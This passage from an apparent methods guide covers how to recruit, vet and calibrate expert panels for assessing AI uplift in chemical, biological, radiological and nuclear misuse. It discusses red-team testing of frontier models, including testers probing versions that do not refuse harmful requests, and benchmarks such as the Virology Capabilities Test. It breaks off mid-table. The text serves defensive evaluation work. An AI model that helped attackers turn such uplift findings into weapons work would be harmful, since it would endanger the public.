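Expert reports on AI and biology can also give different impressions because they address different questions. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) announced a fairly reassuring report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. A committee member, writing for The Connected Ideas Project, described the truth as "neither so dire nor so utopian". RAND, a non-profit research organisation, published a much more alarming paper at the end of the same year. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concludes that AI models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

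The two publications are about different tools. The National Academies committee for *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) studied AI tools trained on biological data, such as programs that predict the shape of a protein. It considered general chatbots only as possible future assistants for operating those tools. The committee used no classified information and says the report isn't meant to be a threat assessment. Brent and McKelvey talked with three general chatbots from 2024.

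The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found that the available tools could design simple molecules but not a new virus from scratch, and that physically making anything remained a bottleneck. Brent and McKelvey found that chatbots gave accurate guidance for work that scientists already knew how to do. These findings can both be true, because a chatbot could be good at explaining known methods even though no specialised tool could design a new virus.

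Earlier work at RAND shows that the type of tool isn't the only thing that matters. Gupta and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND study that found no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with internet access and those of teams with the internet and a language model. Like Brent and McKelvey's work, that study came from RAND and was about general chatbots. But it used models from the summer of 2023, and it measured uplift, meaning whether people did better with a model than without one, whereas Brent and McKelvey assessed whether the models' guidance was accurate.

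The choice of experts probably made some difference too. Two authors are freer to argue a strong position than a committee of 12 that has to agree on its wording. Brent and McKelvey also believe that other assessments exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, and different authors might have reached a milder conclusion from the same conversations.

Still, a lack of suitable people doesn't explain why the committee said nothing about chatbots. According to the biographies in the National Academies' *Assessing and Navigating Biosecurity Concerns and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence Use*, one member led CBRN evaluations of language models at Google DeepMind. Another was the chief scientific officer of a company that engineers cells for industry, and a third was a virologist who had worked in a former Soviet biological warfare facility. The committee had at least one person for every column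 in the table of expertise except policing and intelligence. That gap would be serious if the report were estimating the chance of an attack, but it matters much less in a report about what design tools can do.

Most of the gap between the two publications therefore seems to come from their asking different questions. The exact share is unknown because nobody gave both groups the same question. The Amazon and Nemesys study did ask different experts the same question, and the difference between them ranged from sevenfold on biological plans to none on radiological ones.

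Separate reports on chatbots and biological tools also make less sense than they did in early 2025. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports that the seven language-model agents tested could take the first steps in operating biological tools, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) considers the two technologies together. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026, updated in November) describes laboratories where AI runs experiments with little or no human participation. A panel on AI and biology may now need three people in the "AI systems" column, one each for language models, biological design tools and laboratory automation.

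### Why each field needs its own panel

AI companies often group fields when they set safety thresholds. As Anterola and colleagues show, Anthropic and OpenAI each combine chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind has a single threshold for all four CBRN fields. This grouping is a bad way to choose experts, whatever its merits as policy. Chemists know how often a synthesis fails and biologists know how hard it is to keep biological material alive, but neither has much reason to know about radiation.

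Gupta and colleagues' results differed greatly by field. Both technical and operational experts gave the radiological plans a delivery estimate above the threshold. This was the only field with confirmed material uplift, which led Amazon to add safeguards and test the model again. Graders judged the expertise to be at expert level or above in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological ones. A single CBRN figure would be about 44%, which isn't close to the figure for any of the four fields.

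Some of the difference between chemistry and biology may come from the graders, since the 12 biologists could have stricter standards than the 12 chemists. Graders' standards are much less likely to explain differences between the radiological and nuclear plans, because largely the same technical experts graded both. One panel can therefore cover radiological and nuclear science, as long as it gives a separate answer for each.

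The balance between technical and operational experts should also vary by field. Gupta and colleagues consider technical uplift more important for chemical and biological risks, and operational uplift more important for nuclear smuggling. They also note that no standard university course corresponds to the main nuclear risk, so a list of physics PhDs would be a poor place to start. Operational experts can work across several fields, as long as nobody relies on them to judge the science.

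An organiser could divide the fields further, since a virologist isn't a bacteriologist and many chemists have never made anything in quantity. EFSA's table of profiles records whether a candidate knows the specific subject or only a comparable one. Someone with comparable experience can often fill a seat when the ideal specialist isn't available. Requiring an exact match for every seat would make panels too small to be useful. Even splitting nine scientists evenly among chemistry, biology, and radiological and nuclear science leaves three per panel, no more than in the group of chemists who disagreed so widely about Anthropic's model.

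## Finding candidates and screening them for conflicts of interest

No single search method reaches everyone a panel may need, so organisers usually have to combine several, work out whom they have missed, and then ask what each candidate stands to gain or lose from the panel's answer.

### Where to look

| Method | Mostly reaches | Mostly misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication and grant searches | Academics who lead research | Industrial chemists, technicians, people who can't publish | Staff time |
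| Professional societies and trade associations | Established members, including some in industry | Technicians, non-members, people in other countries | Staff time and waiting for replies |
| Government laboratories and former weapons inspectors | People with experience of dangerous materials or real weapons programmes | Industrial chemists, people in countries without such laboratories | Slow approvals |
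| Nomination by peers | People with a good reputation among colleagues | Anyone outside the nominators' circle | A little of each nominator's time |
| Open calls | Motivated people with time to spare | Busy people and those who never see the call | Reviewing applications |
| Commercial suppliers | PhD scientists who want part-time work | Technicians without a PhD, often people outside the US | Hourly fees |
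| Direct hiring by AI companies | Specialists willing to join the company | Anyone who wants to stay independent or abroad | Salary and equity |

A publication search is the easiest place to start, but it predictably misses some kinds of experts. EFSA warns that experts in industry seldom publish in peer-reviewed journals and often can't make their work public, so it suggests also searching patents, trade publications and conference proceedings. It adds that researchers who failed to replicate a result may never have published that work. Missing these researchers is a serious loss when assessing AI misuse, because they know how often a published method doesn't work. Technicians are even harder to find, since a paper may mention them only in its acknowledgements. The simplest way to find them is probably to ask the heads of laboratories who does the bench work.

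Professional societies can pass a request on to their members. For example, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a non-profit partnership, has a security working group. Its members contributed to EBRC's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), which responded to questions from the US AI Safety Institute. Contacting a group like this is a quick way to find biologists who have already thought about misuse.

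Former weapons inspectors have the very rare experience of seeing real weapons programmes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons employs chemical inspectors, but no international body routinely inspects for biological weapons. UN inspectors last worked in Iraq in 2003, so an inspector who was 40 then is now 63 and may not know today's laboratory methods well. Government scientists are more up to date, but security clearances can limit what they may discuss.

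Commercial suppliers are much faster. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, keeps a permanent listing for biologists and draws on it when a project starts at short notice. A separate listing, *Biology Expert (PhD)*, offered part-time AI safety work at $65 to $70 an hour to people in the United States only. Clients pay more than the advertised rate, since payments to contractors make up 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue, according to the investor-research site Sacra. If that ratio held for this job, the client would pay roughly $93 to $117 an hour, and the 22 hours that SecureBio's three biologists spent probing GPT-5.5 would cost less than $2,600. More senior people would cost more, but their hours would still be a small expense compared with the work of finding the right person.

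Applicants for Mercor's *Life Science Specialist* job uploaded a CV, took an AI interview based on it and submitted a form. This screening is weak because someone who can talk well about the work but can't do it could pass, as Collins did among the physicists. The job also required a PhD, finished or in progress, which ruled out many experienced technicians.

AI companies also hire experts directly. OpenAI advertised for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* with at least eight years of technical CBRN experience, at $158,400 to $320,000 a year plus equity. An employee can work on the problem all year and see confidential results, but isn't an outside assessor, and the equity gives them a stake in the company's success. The job includes inviting "known experts" to OpenAI's bio bounty, which rewards outside researchers for biosafety findings, so one employee's contacts can affect who tests the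 models from outside.

### The European Food Safety Authority's procedure

EFSA's 2014 manual describes how to use these methods to form a panel. The agency's approach is still in use, and *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin et al., 2024) reports 12 courses with 149 participants.

A small steering group begins by mapping the people and institutions involved. In the manual's invented example of contaminated food, the group searches for practitioners and scientists at the same time. It finds practitioners by following the food's journey. National authorities identify the main border posts, trade associations identify importers and processors, and each company names somebody suitable. To find scientists, the group searches the literature and first approaches people with a broad overview of the field. A panel on chemical misuse could follow the ordinary chemical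 trade in the same way, from manufacturer to distributor to customer, to reach production chemists whom a literature search would miss.

The group then asks everyone it has contacted to suggest others, a method called snowballing. EFSA's sample letter to scientists asks particularly for people with knowledge the recipient lacks, and requests names even from those who can't take part. The manual also recommends asking for "counter-experts", who are known to disagree with people already on the list. The group keeps searching until the list is stable and has more names than the panel has places, because some candidates will turn out to be unsuitable, refuse or drop out.

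Candidates next send a CV and fill in a questionnaire about how practical or theoretical their experience is, which judgements they make regularly at work, and how soon they find out whether those judgements were right. The steering group compares the answers with the role profiles. EFSA gives weight to training, relevant experience and output such as papers and reports. It considers job titles, confidence, media appearances and a famous employer to be unreliable signs of expertise, though it accepts that a big name can help recruit others.

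According to EFSA, experts are more likely to respond to an invitation from somebody they know than from a stranger, and to a letter than to an email. EFSA advises telling them at the start how much time the work will take and that they can't veto the results. It also recommends paying expenses and a modest fee for any significant work, because a very large fee might crowd out interest in the question.

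In the example, the group looks for six experts and has four months for the whole project. An assessor who gets access to a new AI model shortly before its release won't have that long and would need to do most of the search in advance.

### How OpenAI chooses outside testers

OpenAI's published process is looser. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that company staff generally make the first decisions about which areas to test, since they have seen early results and know what the new model is likely to do better. They then look for outside testers suited to those areas, who can suggest others. Natural science was a priority for GPT-4, while misinformation and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3. The testers may be individuals, academic groups or specialist organisations.

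OpenAI (2023) used an open call to recruit individuals for a "Red Teaming Network", listing 26 fields of interest, including biology, chemistry and physics. Applicants didn't need experience with AI and could contribute as little as five hours a year, with pay for project work. These conditions make it easier for people with full-time jobs to take part. But the selection criteria included being "passionate about improving AI safety", which probably narrowed the range of views, because a chemist who thinks the danger is exaggerated would be less likely to apply. Another criterion was "no conflicts of interest", but OpenAI didn't define this in the call or explain how it would choose between two qualified chemists.

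The total number of testers isn't very informative either. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI worked on GPT-4o with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. These figures don't show how many of the testers could judge a chemical synthesis.

OpenAI has since used a panel of specialists for biology. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how these specialists tried their own scenarios on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that don't refuse harmful requests. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. The account doesn't include the size of the panel or how OpenAI found its members, so an outsider can't check the panel's coverage.

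### Estimating how many people a search has missed

An organiser can estimate what share of the suitable experts a search has found by making two lists in different ways and counting the names they share. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose a publication search produces 60 qualified biologists and a request to professional societies produces 45, with 15 people on both lists. A third of the second list (15 of 45) is also on the first. If the second list is a fair sample of everyone who is qualified, the first list must contain about a third of them, so the whole pool is about 180:

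pool ≈ first list × second list / shared names = 60 × 45 / 15 = 180

The two lists contain 90 different people (60 + 45 − 15), so the organiser has found about half the estimated pool of 180. This estimate is rough, because chance could easily have produced 12 or 18 shared names instead of 15, which would have given estimates of 225 or 150.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that people on one list are no more likely than anyone else to be on the other. Lists drawn from one social circle are not independent. Suppose 300 people are qualified, of whom 100 meet at the same conferences and 200 work in factories, in government laboratories or abroad. If lists of 60 and 45 names both come entirely from those 100, they will share about 27 names, and the formula will give 60 × 45 / 27 = 100. The organiser will think that the 78 people found are 78% of the pool, when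 they are 26%.

EFSA's rule of searching until the list is stable has the same weakness, because a list also stops growing when everyone on it has named everyone they know. The manual acknowledges that snowballing usually stays within one network, and recommends it only alongside other methods. For the overlap estimate, the second list should start from a new source, such as a patent search or a society in another country. But if the lists are too different, such as one of academics and one of factory chemists, they may share almost nobody, which makes the pool look far too large. Calculating separately for each role profile reduces this problem.

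A profile that treats knowledge of AI as optional also admits far more people. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews with biosecurity experts, one expert said that only a small group worldwide had spent more than a few hundred hours on problems involving both AI and biology. The interviews are at least two years old, so the group has probably grown, but a search for "AI-biosecurity experts" would still lead mostly to people who know one another.

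### Money and careers

Once the organiser has a long list of candidates, they have to find out who has a stake in the assessment's outcome. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, warns in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report however competent the panel was.

The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2025) contains detailed rules for committees that make findings and recommendations. A candidate has a financial conflict if the committee's work could "directly and predictably" affect the finances of the candidate, a partner or dependent child, or an organisation that currently employs or pays the candidate. The table applies the rules to an imaginary committee advising whether one AI company's model needs stricter safeguards.

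| The candidate... | Result |
|---|---|
| works for the company, or is a paid adviser to it | Excluded |
| owns $20,000 of its shares | Excluded (holdings under $15,000 and diversified funds don't count) |
| was a paid adviser three years ago | Allowed, with disclosure |
| advises the company without pay | Allowed, with disclosure |
| has a research grant from the company, awarded on merit and without restrictions | Allowed |
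| published an article last year calling for stricter safeguards | Allowed, with disclosure |

The National Academies let someone with a conflict of interest serve on a committee only if they can't find anyone else who has the required expertise, is available and has no conflict. They must then publish the conflict on their website and in the committee's report. An organiser who searches thoroughly is less likely to need such an exception than one who considers only the ten chemists they already know.

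Applied strictly, these rules would exclude anyone a developer is paying to test its model. That is reasonable for a panel that advises on release, but less so for testing an unreleased model, since the developer decides who gets access. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. Assessors who hope for more work still have a reason not to annoy the company. Unpaid testers can benefit too. Ahmad and colleagues note that early access to a model may give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

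Some safeguards reduce these pressures without banning payment. EBRC recommends outside evaluators who follow a defined process, because some developers may want to rush an evaluation to release their product. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations would assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are usually waits before someone can move between an assessor and the company it assessed.

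Written rules don't guarantee good practice. US law has long required the National Academies to avoid direct conflicts of interest on federally funded committees unless the expertise is essential and unavailable elsewhere. An early study by CSPI, a consumer group, found serious breaches. According to Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*, the Academies announced changes in 2017 after revelations that members had not disclosed ties to industry. They adopted another policy in 2021, which POGO (2021), a government watchdog, called inadequate. The current rules date from January 2025, so POGO's criticism may be out of date.

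The Academies' committee on AI and biosecurity is a useful test of how clear the rules are. Besides the member from Google DeepMind, it included a senior director at Microsoft, a consultant to Microsoft, and a biosecurity scholar who had spent ten days as an expert research participant for OpenAI. The National Academies published these ties in the members' biographies but did not state there whether it considered any of these ties a conflict. It is debatable whether a general report on design tools could "directly and predictably" affect such large companies, though a report on one company's model plainly could.

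Financial rules also overlook interests that a whole field shares. In *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria*, the Animal Welfare Institute complains that 10 of the 13 members of a committee on the future need for primates in research had used animals in their own work. The Institute has an interest too, since it campaigns against such research, but its point applies to AI misuse. A finding of high risk could lead to more funding for biosecurity researchers and more regulation of other biologists. EBRC, which exists to advance engineering biology, told the US government that restricting access to public datasets was probably not feasible and could impede beneficial work. It may well be right, but its members would also be subject to the restrictions.

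Excluding everyone with a stake of this kind would leave no biologists. The Academies ask whether a committee has a suitable range of perspectives and employers. For a panel on AI and biology, that means including both people who could gain and people who could lose if the panel found a serious risk.

### Shared funders

Experts who depend on the same funder may have similar biases even if they have never met. There seems to be no published breakdown of who funds AI-biosecurity work, so it is hard to establish how common shared funding is. Some concentration of funding would be unsurprising, because only a few companies develop the most capable models and organisations that test unreleased models therefore have few possible customers.

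80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, interviewed experts it considered trustworthy and established. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made preventing catastrophes a priority. The experts included researchers and people who award grants for foundations, and only some of them identified with the movement. This indirect evidence suggests a fairly connected field, but it doesn't give any funder's share.

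The experts interviewed didn't all agree. One expected AI systems to help malicious people work out what they needed to know, while another dismissed such concerns about language models as "hyperbolic sci-fi stories". Because the interviews were anonymous, readers can't check whether the two sides had different funders.

The National Academies' rules could easily miss a shared funder. A charitable foundation usually has no financial interest in a committee's conclusions. Candidates don't have to list a foundation's research grants as a relevant relationship if it awards them on merit and without restrictions, even if the foundation has campaigned on the subject. A general clause on public perception might still require disclosure, but the Academies judge whether it does.

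An organiser can ask all candidates who has paid their salaries and research costs over the past five years, and publish the totals. If seven of twelve panellists depend on one foundation, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with separate funders, though they may still be right. The organiser can then compare the average answer of the seven with that of the other five. A large difference would be worth investigating, although it could come from different expertise as much as from funding.

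### Whether strong opinions should exclude someone

There are good reasons to prefer candidates who haven't publicly predicted an AI-enabled catastrophe or ridiculed the idea. People who have done either have a reputation to protect. Many grading decisions are close, and a reviewer who can't decide between a 2 and a 3 for uplift may choose the score that fits what they already believe. Readers who know the reviewer's opinions may then distrust the whole panel.

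But people who have studied a question for years usually have opinions about it, often because of the knowledge that makes them useful. Excluding them would favour candidates who have thought less about the subject or have kept quiet. Strong opinions can also help when experts probe a model, because someone who expects danger will look hard for it and a sceptic will look hard for reasons a plan would fail.

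The National Academies accept people with strong views unless they are closed to new evidence, and may add members with contrasting views. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because few people admit to having a closed mind and a single blunt statement is weak evidence of one. For example, the expert who spoke of "sci-fi stories" also said their priorities had changed because of AI tools for biological design, and wanted urgent government investment in better screening of DNA orders.

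Organisers can test for openness by asking candidates, before they see any results, to write down what they expect and what finding would change their minds. Someone who can't think of such a finding probably shouldn't grade or advise. Hiding from graders which work involved AI, as Amazon and Nemesys did, also makes it harder for them to favour the answer they expected.

Balancing a panel by opinion can misrepresent the field. If nine in ten qualified chemists agree, a panel split evenly between the two sides will produce a misleading average. EFSA accepts that organisers sometimes choose a panellist for balance rather than for the quality of their knowledge. When the panel has to produce a number, it is safer to choose for knowledge first, publish everyone's stated positions, and check whether the result changes much without the most committed people on either side. Organisers can be stricter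 about financial interests, because they can usually find another chemist who doesn't own shares in the company.

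## Testing whether candidates have the expertise they claim

A candidate with no conflicts of interest can still be wrong about the subject. A panel needs accurate judgement, which people with impressive careers don't always have. But organisers usually judge expertise by degrees, years of experience and reputation, because these are easy to look up.

### Degrees, experience and reputation

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested 123 experts in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The experts worked in fields such as medicine, ecology, and plant and animal biosecurity, and ranged from near-beginners to people with 50 years of experience. They first rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to answer questions about the workshop's subject. They then answered five to ten questions whose answers the organisers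 could check, discussed the group's answers, and answered again in private.

The participants agreed closely about who the best experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was between 0.68 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed closely even in workshops where most people were strangers who had each introduced themselves for about a minute.

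But the ratings hardly predicted accuracy. In the final round, the correlation between a person's rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.47 to 0.12 across the workshops, where a negative correlation means that highly rated people made smaller errors. None of the six correlations was statistically significant. Five were negative, and their average, weighted by the number of participants, is about −0.18, which means that reputation accounts for only about 3% of the differences in accuracy.

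The real connection between seniority and accuracy may be somewhat stronger, because five to ten questions measure a person's accuracy only roughly. The organisers had also already picked people with relevant training or experience, and Burgman and colleagues accept that experts generally beat laypeople within their own field. So relevant training is a sensible condition for joining a panel, but seniority is a poor way to choose between two people who both have that training.

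*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) reports similar results for 76 participants in a study of the Great Barrier Reef. Title, age and employer made no clear difference to accuracy or to calibration, which is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Recruitment through professional networks, other participants' recommendations or an advertisement also made no clear difference, though only seven people came through the advertisement. The exception was that the 54 people who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't.

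Experience improves judgement when people soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. A laboratory manager learns within days whether a cell culture has survived. Nobody gets regular feedback on estimates of AI-assisted attacks, so someone who has made such estimates for twenty years may be no more accurate than when they started. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the accurate experts is to test them. Only one of the 124 participants refused to let the researchers use their answers, which may reassure organisers who worry about offending eminent people.

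### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke published a method for this kind of testing in 1991, and researchers have since used it on subjects from volcanoes to food-borne disease. Experts answer the questions the organisers care about, along with some seed questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Calleo (2026) sets out the method's formulas in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*.

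For each question, an expert gives three numbers. The expert should see a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. For example, an expert asked how many of 100 first-year students finished a harmless laboratory procedure might answer 20, 45 and 70. The expert is then claiming a 5% chance that the true number is below 20, a 45% chance each that it is between 20 and 45 or between 45 and 70, and a 5% chance that it is above 70.

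A set of questions can show whether those chances are right, though a single question can't. For example, two virologists, Ana and Ben, might each answer ten seed questions. Ana's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values, from lowest to highest, and Ben's contain 4, 1, 2 and 3. Seven of the ten true values therefore fall outside the ranges that Ben was 90% sure of.

The calibration score compares the share of true values in each interval (s) with the share that the expert claimed (p). For each interval, the organiser calculates s × ln(s/p), where ln is the natural logarithm.

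| Interval | Claimed share | Ana's share | Ana's result | Ben's share | Ben's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% number | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0693 | 0.4 | 0.8318 |
| Between the 5% and 50% numbers | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.0471 | 0.1 | −0.1504 |
| Between the 50% and 95% numbers | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.0471 | 0.2 | −0.1622 |
| Above the 95% number | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0693 | 0.3 | 0.5375 |
| **Sum** | | | **0.0444** | | **1.0567** |

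The organiser multiplies each sum by twice the number of questions, which gives 20 × 0.0444 = 0.89 for Ana and 20 × 1.0567 = 21.1 for Ben. A larger number means a worse match. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a match at least this bad by chance. It is calculated from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of intervals. In a spreadsheet, CHISQ.DIST.RT(0.89, 3) gives Ana a score of about 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. Ben's score is about 0.0001.

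An expert could get a decent calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the information score measures how narrow the ranges are. The organiser finds the smallest range that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If two experts answer 40, 50, 60 and 10, 50, 90, and the true value is between 10 and 90, the full range is 2 to 98. For each interval, the organiser then calculates p × ln(p/r), where r is the share of the full range that the interval takes up.

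For the expert who answered 40, 50 and 60, each outer interval takes up about 0.396 of the range and each inner one about 0.104:

2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.396) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.104) ≈ −0.21 + 1.32 = 1.11

The expert who answered 10, 50 and 90 gets only 0.02. Each expert's information score is the average over all the seed questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, so narrow ranges hardly help someone who is badly calibrated. Suppose Ana's information score is 0.5 and Ben's is 1.5, because Ben gave narrower ranges. Ana gets 0.83 × 0.5 = 0.415 and Ben gets 0.0001 × 1.5 = 0.00015, so Ana has more than 99.9% of the weight.

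There is also a cut-off, and anyone whose calibration score is below it gets no weight at all. To set it, the organiser combines the experts' answers using different cut-offs, scores each combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off that does best. (Weighting is only one of several ways to combine estimates.)

Ten questions are enough to catch Ben, but not someone who is moderately overconfident. Suppose two true values fall below an expert's ranges, three between the lower bound and the median, three between the median and the upper bound, and two above the ranges. The expert has missed four of ten with ranges that should miss one, but still scores 0.10. With twenty questions and the same proportions, the score would be 0.006. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) also recommends weighing the benefit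 of extra questions against the time experts need to answer them.

### Whether seed questions predict anything else

The early evidence for Cooke's weights was weaker than it looked. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) recounts a comparison in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 sets of expert judgements. But the researchers who ran it measured success with Cooke's own formula, on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights.

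In cross-validation, a fairer test, researchers set the weights using some of the seed questions and score the result on the others. Eggstaff and colleagues did this in 2014 for nearly all the studies Cooke's group had collected, and found that Cooke's weights significantly outperformed equal ones. In 2017 Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seed questions in each of 33 newer studies to set the weights, and Cooke's weights did better in 26 of them. That advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weights were better calibrated on the held-back questions. A safety assessor more worried about missing a danger than about giving a wide range might reasonably prefer equal weights.

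Calleo notes that earlier critics had shown the weights to be sensitive to the choice of seed questions. They had also pointed out that the calibration score isn't a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that experts don't always score best by stating what they really believe. For example, if the true answers to ten questions all fall inside an expert's 90% ranges, five on each side of the expert's middle estimates, the expert scores only 0.55. The expert could have scored 0.83 by deliberately missing two questions.

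An expert's errors on different seed questions also tend to be correlated. If all ten questions came from one laboratory trial in which beginners did much worse than anyone expected, that one surprise would make most of the true values fall in the lowest intervals, even for careful experts. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% when the questions were related. Calleo also estimates that in three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

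The simplest correction is to calculate the score as if there were fewer questions. If Ben's ten questions are worth only five independent ones, 21.1 falls to 10.6 and the score rises from 0.0001 to 0.014, which is still poor but more than a hundred times higher. Organisers can therefore use calibration scores to spot people like Ben, but shouldn't rely heavily on the exact weights.

The most important criticism of seed questions is that good performance on them may not carry over to the questions being assessed. Cross-validation can't resolve this, because the held-back questions are seed questions too. Someone who is well calibrated about how many students finish a procedure may be badly calibrated about the chance of a successful attack, and there are too few attacks to check. Good scores on seed questions are better evidence for the parts of the problem that people can observe, such as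 how often a laboratory step fails. This is another reason to split a big question into parts.

### Seed questions for AI misuse

Burgman and colleagues recommend seed questions of the same kind as the ones the panel will have to answer. They suggest using unpublished results, and data from earlier cases or other places. For a panel on AI misuse, an organiser could try these:

| Source | Whom it would test | Main drawback |
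|---|---|---|
| Results of a trial with beginners, before publication | People who judge whether beginners could do laboratory work | One surprise affects every question |
| Unpublished results of harmless experiments | Bench scientists | Researchers have to agree to share them |
| Completion rates in teaching laboratories | Bench scientists and technicians | Students have an instructor to help them |
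| Less famous cases from a database of past plots | Operational experts | Specialists may remember the case |
| Test scores of a model that is about to come out | People who judge AI systems | The questions last only until the release |

The organiser can use any of these sources without writing down anything dangerous. Academics have already supplied OpenAI with unpublished results for testing a model, so it is realistic to ask researchers for such data. Taking a few questions from each relevant source would be sensible.

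### How the Virology Capabilities Test used experts

Experts can also show what they know by writing test questions and answering other people's. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how virologists did both for the organisation's Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio recruited them by email and at the American Society of Virology's annual meeting. Contributors needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and averaged just under six. One year is a low bar for an expert, but people at that stage often do a lot of laboratory work themselves.

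Sixty-eight virologists submitted more than 500 questions based on their own experiments. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, without authors and reviewers knowing each other's names. SecureBio also removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

To get an expert baseline, SecureBio asked virologists which methods they knew best and gave each of them questions on those methods. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), the virologists hadn't helped to write or review the questions they received. They scored 22.1% on average, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Matching questions to specialities is much fairer than asking a flu researcher about every kind of virus. But SecureBio relied on the virologists' own judgment of what they knew best, and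 Burgman and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own expertise match their peers' opinions of them much more closely than they match accuracy.

Each question had between four and ten statements, and to get it right a virologist had to pick every true statement and no false one. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a seven-statement question right only 21% of the time (0.8⁷). A virologist with an average score may therefore know the subject quite well.

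Companies still use this baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives an expert score of 21.1% on the questions without images. It lists 279 questions in the full test, compared with 322 in SecureBio's original, so readers comparing scores from different reports should check which questions each score covers.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Experts also write answer keys, and a wrong key lowers the scores of everyone who knows the right answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced a test of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, audited the test's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using independent experts and an AI system that searches the literature. According to the summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly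 contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation.

One cause was hurried checking. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the test's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. Another likely cause is that the organisers looked for questions that AI models got wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer in the key, and models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. The organisers then keep 190 sound questions and probably all 50 faulty ones, which raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%.

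FutureHouse's figure may be too high, but later checks also found many problems. In the organisers' own audits, experts disagreed with about 15% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if a single reviewer's dissent counts as disagreement. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions and could approve only 668 unchanged, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised test. Experts made the final decisions, but AI models' answers were part of the evidence, so the new answer key may be slightly biased in the models' favour.

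Experts can also disagree on whether an answer key is wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), doctoral students in physics examined 250 questions on which graders had rejected a model's answer, to decide whether the question, the grader or the model was at fault. Two students looked at 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56 (29%). A third review settled each disagreement. One expert's approval is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. Organisers should pay at least two experts to work through each question independently and a third to settle disputes, and should give them much longer than five minutes.

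### Novices with AI against experts without it

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices' scores with expert baselines on tasks done entirely on a computer. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered the written questions, sometimes with several AI models and sometimes with only the internet. With AI, they beat the expert baseline on three of the four tests that had one. The table gives the scores for SecureBio's three tests, including one on which experts scored higher.

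| Test | Novices with internet | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
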